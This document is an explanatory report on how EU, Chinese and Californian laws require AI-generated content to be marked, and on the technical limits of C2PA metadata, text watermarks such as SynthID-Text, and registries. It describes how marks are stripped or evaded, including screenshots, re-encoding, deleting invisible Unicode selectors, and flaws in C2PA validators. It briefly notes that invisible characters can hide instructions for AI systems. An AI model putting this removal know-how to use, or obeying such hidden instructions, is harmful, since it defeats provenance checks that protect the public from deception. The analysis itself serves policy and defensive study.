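# Technical limits on legally required marking of AI-generated content

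## What the laws require and the three ways to comply

Marking AI-generated content means adding a software-readable signal that a machine produced or altered the content. People normally cannot see or hear the signal. China made such marks compulsory for AI providers in September 2025, and the European Union followed in August 2026. California's legislature chose 2 August 2026 as the start date for its law. The reasons for the three laws are much the same. Generated text, pictures and voices have become hard to tell from human work, and lawmakers worry about large-scale fraud, impersonation and manipulation.

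Suppose a letting agent asks a chatbot when a landlord has to return a tenant's deposit, pastes the answer of about 300 words into an email, changes the greeting and sends it. The email doesn't include the chat window's notice that answers come from AI. Nothing attached to a file could come with the answer either, because it was never a file. The company behind the chatbot may have steered the choice of words to form a statistical pattern, which the email would still contain, and it may have kept a copy of the answer on its servers. If it did neither, the writing style is the only remaining evidence that AI wrote the answer. Some software guesses from style, but Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's voluntary code on the subject, judged such "forensic" detection too immature to meet the legal standard.

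EU law gives separate duties to the providers and deployers of AI systems. The provider, the company or person that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, must add a mark, which is a signal for machines. The deployer, an organisation or professional that uses the system, must in some cases add a label, which is a notice that a person can see or hear. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark in place of a label.

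The letting agent uses the chatbot for work and so counts as a deployer. But an email to one tenant is not a publication, so the agent does not have to label it. The provider has to mark the chatbot's answer however it is later used. For most private and business correspondence, the EU rule therefore requires only the provider's mark.

The provider is not always obvious. The agent's chatbot may come from a property-software firm that built it on another company's language model. The software firm is the provider because it sells the system under its own name. It may rely on the model developer's mark, but it stays responsible if that mark is missing or poor. The law firm DLA Piper warns in *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) that each company in a chain of suppliers may assume another is handling the duty when none of them is.

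### The wording of Article 50(2)

The provision requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that software can detect it as "artificially generated or manipulated". The technology they use must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". That judgement depends on the peculiarities and limits of each kind of content, the cost of implementation, and the recognised state of the art. The requirement does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's input, or uses that the law authorises for fighting crime.

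The marking requirement covers only the four listed content types. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define text as a sequence of characters or numbers that humans can read and interpret. Content that mixes human and machine work still counts as synthetic, such as an AI answer with a human-written greeting above it. Providers must both mark the content and make a means of detection available.

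The Commission considers a solution effective if it finds the provider's marks and lets people tell the provider's output from other content. Reliability is accuracy under normal conditions, across all the kinds of content the system produces. Robustness is accuracy after the content has been altered in ordinary ways or deliberately attacked. Interoperability means that detection works across different providers' systems, whichever technique each uses. For the deposit email, a reliable detector would recognise the answer as it stood in the chat window, and a robust one would still recognise it after the agent had cut two sentences and reworded a third.

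The words "as far as this is technically feasible" qualify the sentence about the quality of the marks. The requirement to mark, one sentence earlier, has no such qualifier. Read literally, this means that a provider that can manage only a weak mark for some type of content must still apply it.

Under the European Commission's interpretation, a solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology and engineering practice. Providers need not use anything that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. The test is objective, so a company cannot use its own lack of staff or money as an excuse. The state of the art means what the field accepts as good practice, which may lag behind the newest research, and providers have to adapt as it changes. Cost is relevant where a technique would add little to people's ability to recognise AI content.

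The Commission justifies most full exemptions from the marking duty by the purpose of the rule. Article 50(2) aims to help people recognise machine-made content, so the Commission leaves out content that people are not meant to read or act on. On this basis it excludes very short outputs, source code and exchanges between machines, and it counts translation among the minor alterations that need no mark. It also exempts technical output that stays inside a company, on grounds of proportionality and under strict conditions. It accepts infeasibility as grounds for exemption only for real-time content, such as scenes in a video game, that nobody records or passes on. Even then, the people who see it must know that AI is generating it.

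Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, extended the deadline only for Article 50(2), giving providers of systems already on the market before that day until 2 December 2026. Every generative system within the scope now has to comply, but providers do not have to mark what their systems produced before August. An unmarked answer from October 2026 may therefore be lawful if it came from a system that was on the market in July.

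The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two ceilings applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000.

### The legal force of the Act, the Code and the Guidelines

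Only the AI Act and the Omnibus that amended it are binding law. The Code of Practice and the Guidelines cannot add to or reduce a provider's legal duties.

The Code is voluntary. Six independent experts led the drafting, with three rounds of consultation, and published the final version on 10 June 2026. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. That count includes both providers and deployers, since the Code has a part for each. Signatories must carry out measures worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

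Signing the Code gives a provider a practical advantage but not immunity. According to *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026), a study from the economics and law departments of Argentina's Universidad Nacional del Sur, the Commission assessed the Code as adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did the same a day later. Authorities will now concentrate on whether signatories keep their commitments, and they may count compliance with the Code in a company's favour when they set a fine. But adherence is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met Article 50(2), and it does not create the presumption of conformity that the Act attaches to harmonised technical standards.

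A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other means that its solution is adequate. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis against the Code and says that these providers can expect more requests for information. They will therefore probably have to compare their solutions with the Code anyway.

The Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of Article 50. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. On 20 July 2026, the Commission approved only the content of the Guidelines, according to that day's cover note, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), although Delbianco and colleagues write that it adopted them on that date. The Guidelines were to be formally adopted, and to start applying, once all language versions were ready. On its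 page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, the Commission describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions, with Romanian missing.

The Act itself contains the exception for standard editing, but the exclusion of source code appears only in the Guidelines. A provider that leaves code unmarked is therefore relying on an interpretation that the Court could reject.

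### Metadata, watermarks and registries

Article 50(2) does not prescribe a technique. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, lists examples, which can be grouped into three ways of recording where content came from.

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file, stating, for example, that a certain system generated an image at a certain time. The provider signs the record cryptographically, so anyone who checks the signature can tell whether someone has changed the record. If someone deletes the whole record, however, the file looks like any other file without metadata.

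A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it can consist of tiny changes spread across the pixels. In text, the provider's software uses a secret key to favour certain words as the model writes, and a detector with the key tests whether those words appear more often than expected by chance. The pattern remains when the text is copied, but rewriting gradually removes it.

A registry leaves the content unchanged. The provider stores its past outputs, or fingerprints of them (short codes computed from each output), and later checks a text or file of uncertain origin against those records. The deposit email would match as long as the provider had kept the answer and the agent had not changed it too much. The drawback is that somebody has to keep a very large record of what people received from their chatbots.

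### Two layers of marking, and one for plain text

Bontcheva and colleagues start from the finding that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for audio, images, video and text inside a file. Signatories must therefore apply at least two layers to such content, signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that serves as a back-up if the metadata is lost. Registries are optional, and a provider that relies on one alone does not comply with the Code. In the Commission's reading, the Act is less strict and lets a provider use a single technique that meets the legal standard. The Code also allows this if a signatory can prove that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers together.

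One of the Code's two exceptions covers AI systems inside physical products that work in a closed environment and mainly give instructions, such as a car's navigation system. These systems need only one layer of marking, as long as technical barriers keep the output from leaving the product.

The other exception is free-form text, meaning text outside any file, such as words in a chat window. It cannot carry metadata, so the watermark alone is sufficient. If the letting agent had downloaded the same 300 words as a document in a format that supports metadata, the provider would have had to include both marks. Because the agent copied them from the screen, the provider needs only the watermark. Very short text does not need even the watermark, and the Code's firm duty begins above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

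The exception is hard to avoid, but it removes the back-up where the remaining mark is weakest. The drafters concede that watermarks may be less reliable in free-form text than in very long text, so they let signatories reserve the detector for verified experts. Under the Code, the provider of the letting agent's chatbot must watermark the answer, but the tenant who receives it may have no way to check for the watermark.

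### Text in the Chinese and Californian laws

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued in March 2025, also cover text, along with images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They require both visible and hidden labels. The compulsory hidden label goes in the file's metadata, and the Measures only encourage watermarks, so an answer that a user copies as plain text can lose its compulsory hidden label. California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, as amended by AB 853 in 2025) requires providers of AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in image, video and audio content. It does not cover text, so it does not apply to the deposit email. Of the three laws, only Article 50(2) requires marks in text to be robust, which is why the technical difficulties with text are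 mainly a European legal problem.

### Tokens, entropy and false positives

Whether the pasted answer can carry a usable mark depends on how a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities.

Entropy measures, in bits, how much choice the chatbot has at a step. The usual formula is H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the only four possible tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. After the chatbot writes "you must return the deposit within 14", the token "days" might have a probability of 0.99. If a single other token has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

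A text watermark works by favouring some tokens over others, so it needs steps where more than one token would fit. Where only one fits, the software cannot favour another without spoiling the answer. In their analysis of SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses for its Gemini models, Delbianco and colleagues show that the signal from a step falls to zero when the next token is certain. Entropy, which measures the available choice in bits, adds up over a text. A 400-token answer offers 400 bits at an average of 1 bit per token, but only 40 at 0.1 bits. Short texts and texts with little freedom of wording are therefore hard to watermark.

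The detector then computes a score for the text and reports the text as marked if the score passes a threshold. Unmarked text sometimes scores high by chance, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content wrongly reported as marked. At a rate of 1%, a company that checked 100,000 unmarked emails would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. A higher threshold reduces that number, but the detector then misses more marked text, especially when it is short or edited. Article 50(2) does not specify an acceptable rate for either error.

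Besides human writing, unmarked content also includes the output of other providers' models, output that the same provider did not have to mark, and text from which someone has removed the mark. Delbianco and colleagues therefore insist that a negative result does not establish human authorship. A positive result on the deposit email would tie much of the wording to one provider's system, but it would not show who pasted the answer into the email or whether the agent had checked it first.

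## Signed metadata: a record attached to the file

Suppose the letting agent now asks an AI image generator for a picture of a furnished living room to use in an advertisement. The result is a file, so it has room for a record of its origin. The Code requires signed metadata that states that AI generated or altered the content and includes a time-stamp. The Code does not name a format, but the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), an industry standards body, concludes that only the specification of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) fits the description.

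Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began the work in 2021. Camera makers, news agencies, Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok have since joined, and the records are known publicly as Content Credentials. In security guidance published in January 2025, the U.S. Department of Defense said it expected ISO, the international standards body, to adopt the specification soon. In April 2026 the specification was still an industry document, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the system.

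### How a provider makes a record and a reader checks it

The image generator first writes a list of statements, which C2PA calls assertions. For the living-room picture, these would give the action ("created"), the name of the software, and the source type ("trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the agreed code for the output of a trained model).

The software then ties these statements to the picture with a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. Changing a single byte produces a completely different code. If F stands for the bytes and H for the hash function, the record contains h = H(F). The calculation skips parts of the file, called the exclusion range, because the record itself has to fit inside the file and a photographer may later want to delete a detail such as the location.

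Next, the provider signs the statements and the hash with a private key that only it should hold. A certificate in the record links the key to the provider's name. C2PA (2025) uses existing standards for this, including X.509 certificates, which websites also use to prove their identity. An independent service can add a trusted time-stamp, which C2PA describes as "proof of existence" for the file and its record at that time. The signed package is called a manifest.

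Anyone can check the picture with a program called a validator. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification sets the order of the checks. The validator finds the most recent manifest and checks the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. It then checks the statements and, finally, the content, by computing the hash of the file it was given, H(F′), and comparing the result with h. It also looks for the signer on a list of trusted certificates, since anybody can create a key and sign with it.

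### What a valid record proves

A valid record shows that the holder of a particular key signed its statements and that nobody has altered them since. It does not show that the statements are true, as Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*. This hardly matters when an AI provider marks its own output, because the provider has no obvious reason to pass off a real photograph as synthetic. But the statements can still be vague. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a help page for the company's AI model, describes the record as a signal that Claude processed the file, which includes merely converting a document that a person wrote.

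C2PA's security claims are disputed. Golaszewski and colleagues analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and tested several validators approved by C2PA's certification programme. They found that an attacker can replace the time-stamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. They also changed the GPS location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro without breaking the signature, since the phone places the location in the exclusion range. In another case, a photographer had shown that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025. Months later, one validator still accepted the signature and another rejected it, but neither reported the revocation. The specification makes checking for revocation optional for privacy reasons.

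These weaknesses mainly help someone pass off a fake as genuine, which is a different problem from marking AI output. The findings about ordinary use are more troubling for Article 50(2). An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025. The unchanged file failed a year later, partly because certificates had expired. Validators also gave conflicting results on whether AI had made an image. A provider could thus sign every picture correctly and still have its marks become unreadable or disputed within a year. Version 2.3 and the Pixel phone incorporated some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4 addressed none of the team's concerns.

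### How a file loses its record

If the letting agent takes a screenshot of the living-room picture, the computer creates a new file from only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Saving the picture with a program that ignores C2PA also removes the record. Another program might copy the record but compress the image again, and then the hash no longer matches. Nemecek and colleagues point out that any re-encoding or change of format has this effect, even if the picture looks identical.

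C2PA offers two remedies. An editing program that supports the standard can sign a new manifest that includes the old one as an "ingredient", but this preserves the history only if every program that handles the file takes part. The other remedy is a soft binding, either a fingerprint of how the picture looks or a watermark in its pixels, which can reconnect a changed picture with a record kept elsewhere. But fingerprints that tolerate small changes also allow an attacker to construct a different picture that matches.

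*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the limit structural because the system is opt-in and because screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record. The living-room picture without metadata might therefore be a photograph, an AI image from a provider that ignores the law, or an AI image that lost its record when the agent sent it through a messaging app.

### Plain text and invisible characters

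Plain text has no place to store metadata because it is only a sequence of character codes. When the agent copies the chatbot's answer about the deposit, the clipboard passes on those codes and perhaps some formatting. If the answer came from a signed document, the record stays in that document.

C2PA has nevertheless specified a way to put a record into plain text. It uses the 256 variation selectors in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. These invisible characters normally follow a visible one and choose between versions of it, such as a plain symbol and an emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. Software turns the signed manifest into a run of selectors and adds it to the text. According to the documentation of the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, these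 characters persist through copy and paste. For source code, C2PA has a separate method that puts the record in a comment block, as the software library *c2pa_structured_text* does.

The scheme conflicts with Unicode, the standard it is built on. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, told the Unicode Consortium's technical committee that C2PA uses valid characters in a non-conformant way, because a variation selector is supposed to modify the character before it. The minutes of the committee's January 2026 discussion record concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and a recommendation to set up a formal liaison with C2PA. In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026), in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant*, proposed that software should display misplaced selectors as the empty boxes that appear when a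 font lacks a symbol. They proposed this for security, because invisible characters can hide instructions for an AI system from a human reader.

Under such a rule, the mark would become visible. If a manifest took up 5,000 bytes, the agent's 300-word answer would show 5,000 boxes alongside its roughly 1,800 characters of text.

Even where the characters stay hidden, the method achieves little in the deposit email. The agent has changed the greeting, so the hash no longer matches the text. If the agent had copied only one paragraph, the run of selectors might have been in another. Mail programs and web forms may delete the selectors as unnecessary characters, and a few lines of code can remove them deliberately without changing the visible text. The Code's premise that free-form text "cannot transport metadata" is therefore not strictly true, but no provider could rely on invisible characters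 to meet the Act's robustness requirement.

### What platforms do with the records

Most people see images and video on social media, so much depends on the companies that run the platforms. Nine platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, say they look for signatures attached during production, according to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of their policies.

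In October 2025, a reporter generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a C2PA record and posted it on eight platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the clip was not real, and they had to open the description to see this. One video cannot establish how often platforms label AI content, but chance is unlikely to explain why all eight removed the record. In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported a larger test in which five platforms correctly labelled 169 of 516 posts (33%).

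Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a September test in which 17 files from ten AI tools were uploaded to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signals of AI origin. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

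| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The two columns come from different sets of files, so comparing them does not give an exact measure of progress. Instagram seems to have improved, since in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. But a label does not prove that a platform read the metadata. YouTube, which also has an internal detection system, labelled a Luma video whose only mark was a visible logo. TikTok says it reads C2PA records, yet it did not label either of the OpenAI files, which contained valid ones.

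Part of the explanation is that platforms and AI companies use different formats. IPTC compared the March audit results with the metadata in the files. Meta's AI tool wrote the AI notice into ordinary photo metadata, and Instagram read that field but not C2PA. LinkedIn read C2PA but not that field. Pinterest read both, but it recognised OpenAI's C2PA records and not Google's, because the two companies followed different versions of the specification. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the notice in both places. Article 50(2) requires marks to be interoperable, but in March 2026 the most mature marking technology was not interoperable even among members of the coalition that designed it.

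Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts again, to see what someone checking a file or sharing it elsewhere would receive. Most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were the ones Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could find, including Google's SynthID watermark, which is embedded in the image itself. TikTok consistently added a new record to the files it had labelled, and some YouTube downloads contained C2PA data. So a platform may read a record, show a label to its own users and then pass the file on without the record.

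Results were worse for real posts than for test files. The same team had experts examine 500 of more than 10,000 posts on politically sensitive or AI-related topics. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified carried a label from the platform, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Platforms have begun to pressure people to disclose the AI content they post. Puri (2026) reported in *Meta Blocks Unlabelled Photorealistic AI Images From Instagram Recommendations* that Meta will restrict recommendations of realistic AI images, video and audio on Instagram and Facebook if the creator has not disclosed them. Creators can appeal if they believe the detection was wrong.

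### China's duty to check

Under Article 5 of China's labelling Measures, the hidden label that a provider puts in a file's metadata states that the content is synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. Article 6 requires platforms that distribute content to check the metadata of uploaded files for this label and display a clear notice if they find it. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares that AI was involved, the notice must say that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform detects other traces of generation, it must flag the file as suspected AI content. In each case, the platform adds its own name or code to the metadata.

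If the letting agent's picture reached a Chinese platform with its metadata intact, viewers would see a notice even if the agent didn't disclose that the picture was AI-generated. A screenshot would lose the metadata, so the platform would have to rely on the agent's honesty or its own detection. The Measures also do not require a cryptographic signature, so anyone with a metadata editor could forge a label or change the provider's name. Article 10 bans malicious deletion, alteration and forgery of labels, as well as tools for these purposes.

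WeChat, Douyin and Weibo announced labelling functions when the Measures took effect in September 2025. None of the upload tests described above included a platform from mainland China, so they don't show how many AI-generated files these functions label. Some indirect evidence about providers comes from Rijsbosch and colleagues, who found AI metadata in files from CapCut and Kling, which belong to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Kuaishou. Kling's metadata had little effect outside China, where only one of seven uploads was labelled.

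### When the record and the watermark disagree

The Code's two layers of marking can give conflicting results. Suppose the agent opens the living-room picture in a photo editor, brightens it and exports it. The editor signs a new C2PA record that lists an edit and the editor's name but leaves out the source type. A validator then reports a valid record with no sign of AI, while a watermark detector reports an AI image because the provider's watermark is still in the pixels.

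Nemecek and colleagues produced this situation without breaking any cryptography. They generated 500 images, embedded a 256-bit watermark and signed the images with a record that described them as edited in a photo program. C2PA permits this because it does not require signers to declare that AI was involved. Before signing, they also compressed the images, cropped them or simulated a screenshot. They counted the watermark as present if the detector recovered at least 75% of the bits, where guessing would give about 50%. Software that compared the watermark with the signed record classified all 3,500 test images correctly.

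That perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, and their disturbances imitated normal use rather than deliberate attempts to erase it. They also signed with a certificate they made themselves, which a validator that requires trusted signers would flag. A real deception would have to go through an editing tool with an accepted certificate, but such tools are common, and the person using one need not intend to deceive anybody.

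In the agent's case both layers are accurate, since a person edited the picture and a machine generated it, but the record misleads by leaving out the AI generation. Anyone checking the picture should therefore give more weight to a watermark that is present than to a record that does not mention AI. This rule can still fail, because researchers have transplanted watermarks from some open-source tools onto other images, which could make a genuine photograph look synthetic. The Code requires detection results to indicate, where technically feasible, whether they come from metadata, a watermark or another technique, so a user who receives both results can at least see that they differ.

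### The Code's rules against removing metadata

Signatories must make "best efforts" to preserve metadata marks. If someone uploads a marked image to an AI system for editing, the system should keep the mark, as far as this is technically feasible and an open standard makes the mark recognisable. Providers may still change metadata in good faith, for example to keep it accurate after processing, or for security audits and research.

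Signatories must also prohibit users from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks. They can do this in their terms of use or in the system's documentation. For open-source systems, a note recommending the practice is enough. The provider is not responsible if users ignore the prohibition, and a screenshot taken for convenience would hardly count as intentional removal. The Code also bars signatories from offering or advertising tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks.

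Social networks and search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve metadata. The law firm Slaughter and May finds limited comfort in the Code here, because the Code's idea of end-to-end transparency depends on a fragmented online environment. DLA Piper observes that buyers of AI tools often seek contractual commitments to preserve metadata, and advises them to ask whether the marks survive processing in their own systems. Such a contract binds the advertising agency or software supplier that signed it, but not the social network where the picture ends up.

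The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but it does not make them compulsory. California's AB 853 is stricter. From January 2027, it requires large platforms to make provenance information available to users and bars them from knowingly stripping it from uploaded content.

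## Text watermarks: a pattern in the choice of words

The letting agent's email about the deposit has no metadata to preserve, so any mark it carries must be in the wording.

### How the software picks the next token

Suppose the chatbot has written "At the end of the tenancy, the landlord must". The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities with the formula p(v) = e^(s(v)) / Σ e^(s(u)), where s(v) is the score of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Say only three words are likely: "return" with 50%, "repay" with 30% and "refund" with 20%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 gives "return", one between 0.5 and 0.8 gives "repay", and anything higher gives "refund". The software adds the chosen word to the text, and the model starts again with the longer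 text as its input.

Developers can often adjust the probabilities before the software draws a token. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a choice of 80% to 20% becomes 94% to 6%, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. Two other settings discard unlikely tokens: top-k keeps the k most likely ones, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. The letting agent never sees these settings, but the property-software firm that built the chatbot may have changed them. The watermark can only use the choice among tokens that remains after these adjustments.

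A provider can build a pattern into this process either by changing the probabilities or by changing where the random number comes from.

### Raising the odds of a secret list

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed the best-known method for changing the probabilities. According to *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (Souverain, 2025), for each new token the software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token.

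If δ is 2, the odds of a green word against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Two words that were equally likely, one green and one red, now have probabilities of 88% and 12%. The detector recomputes the lists, counts the green tokens and compares the count with what chance would produce, none of which requires the language model. With lists of equal size, the test statistic for a text of T tokens with G green ones is z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2). In a text of 400 tokens, chance would give about 200 green ones. A count of 260 gives z = 6. If the tokens were independent, about one unmarked text in a billion would score that high.

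The drawback is that the watermark slightly changes what the model writes. Suppose that after "you must return the deposit within 14", the word "days" has a probability of 99% and a wrong alternative has the other 1%. If "days" is red and the alternative is green, the alternative rises to about 7%, and the tenant is seven times as likely to read a wrong deadline. A smaller δ does less damage but leaves a weaker pattern. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) calls such methods distortion-based and reports that the loss of quality, though modest, usually shows up as higher perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

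### Changing only the source of randomness

The other family of watermarks leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. To a reader without the key, this number is as unpredictable as a truly random one. Someone with the key can recompute the number used at each step and check whether the words agree with it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The game plays the same, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves could work out where they came from.

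In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson traces the idea to a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022 but never published as a paper. The scheme gives each token v a keyed number u(v) between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the highest value of u(v)^(1/p(v)). Each token v is still chosen with exactly its original probability p(v), but the chosen token tends to have a u(v) close to 1, and the detector tests for this. The detector does not need the probabilities, which nobody keeps once the chatbot has written the answer.

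### SynthID-Text, step by step

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which also underlies the watermark in Anthropic's Claude models, replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

The software first computes a seed from the key and the last few tokens, four in the experiments. In the deposit example these are the comma and the words "the", "landlord" and "must". The software then uses the seed to give each token in the vocabulary a g-value of 0 or 1 for each round, or layer, of the tournament, as if by tossing a coin.

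Next, the software draws candidate words according to the model's own probabilities. A three-layer tournament needs 2³ = 8 candidates. Since likely words come up more often, the eight might be "return" four times and "repay" and "refund" twice each. The software pairs them at random. In each pair, the word with the higher g-value advances, and a coin toss decides ties. The software then pairs the four winners in the second layer, with new g-values, and the last two in the third.

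| Word | Original probability | g-value in layer 1 | g-value in layer 2 | g-value in layer 3 | Probability after three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 13% |
| repay | 30% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 28% |
| refund | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59% |

With these g-values, "return" loses to any other word in the first layer, so it advances only when paired with another "return". Suppose one "return", one "refund" and two copies of "repay" advance. In the second layer, "return" and "refund" each beat a "repay". "Refund" then beats "return" in the final, and the chatbot writes "the landlord must refund".

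Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. The software can instead calculate how each layer changes the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula as p′(w) = p(w) · (1 + g(w) − r), where r is the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. In the first layer of the example, r is 0.5, so "return" drops from 50% to 25%, while "repay" rises to 45% and "refund" to 30%. Two more rounds of the same calculation give the last column of the table.

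The large rise from 20% to 59% applies only to this key after these four tokens. After a different phrase the g-values are different, and the watermark may favour "return". Over all possible seeds, g(w) and r both average one half, so the average of p′(w) is exactly p(w).

That result depends on each match having two competitors. If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the first word still wins 90% of the time on average with two competitors, but only 88.2% of the time with three. Providers can use three to get a stronger mark and accept some loss of quality. Dathathri and colleagues call this configuration distortionary.

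Detection reverses the process. The detector splits the text into tokens, recomputes the seed at each position and looks up the g-values of the word that is actually there. "Refund" contributes 1, 1 and 1, whereas "return" would have contributed 0, 1 and 0. The simplest score is the average over all T tokens and m layers:

Score = (1 / mT) · Σ g(token, layer)

Unmarked text scores about 0.5 because its author chose the words without regard to the key, while marked text scores higher. A 400-token answer with 30 layers gives 12,000 g-values, but these provide less evidence than 12,000 independent coin tosses because the g-values for each token are related.

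Dathathri and colleagues also trained a detector on marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a text is marked. It performs better than the plain average, but *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, objects that the detector's scores are not p-values. A p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, which a court or regulator might well want to know. Dathathri and colleagues instead set the threshold by experiment, so that 1% of unmarked test texts scored above it. Google's released detector has two thresholds and answers "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain".

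### What "distortion-free" leaves out

The guarantee that the probabilities stay the same on average covers only one token at a time. When the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, the seed is also the same, so the tournament favours the same words again. This can push the model into repeating itself. SynthID-Text therefore keeps a list of the four-token contexts it has already used in an answer and does not mark the next token when one recurs. As a result, an answer with many stock phrases has fewer marked tokens than its length suggests.

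The list normally starts empty for each answer. If twenty letting agents ask the same chatbot the same question about deposits, the same key favours the same words after "the landlord must" each time. Their answers will resemble each other more than unmarked answers would, although each one alone is just as good. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge this loss of variety. Remembering contexts across several answers could reduce it, but that takes more computation and can make the mark harder to detect.

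### Why entropy limits the signal

For a tournament with one layer, a short calculation shows exactly how much signal the model's choice at each step allows.

The software draws two candidates. The probability that both are the same token is C = Σ p(v)², the sum of the squared probabilities. If they are the same, there is nothing to choose between, and the g-value of the winner is 1 with a probability of one half, as in unmarked text. If they differ, the winner has a g-value of 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time, so its g-value is 1 with a probability of three quarters. Together this gives:

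P(g = 1) = C · 1/2 + (1 − C) · 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

The second term, (1 − C)/4, is the bias that the watermark adds. Delbianco and colleagues use the same formula in their analysis of what providers can promise under Article 50(2).

| Choice at each step | C | Bias (1 − C)/4 | Extra 1s in 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely words | 0.5 | 0.125 | 50 |
| Ten equally likely words | 0.1 | 0.225 | 90 |
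| One token at 99%, one at 1% | 0.9802 | about 0.005 | 2 |

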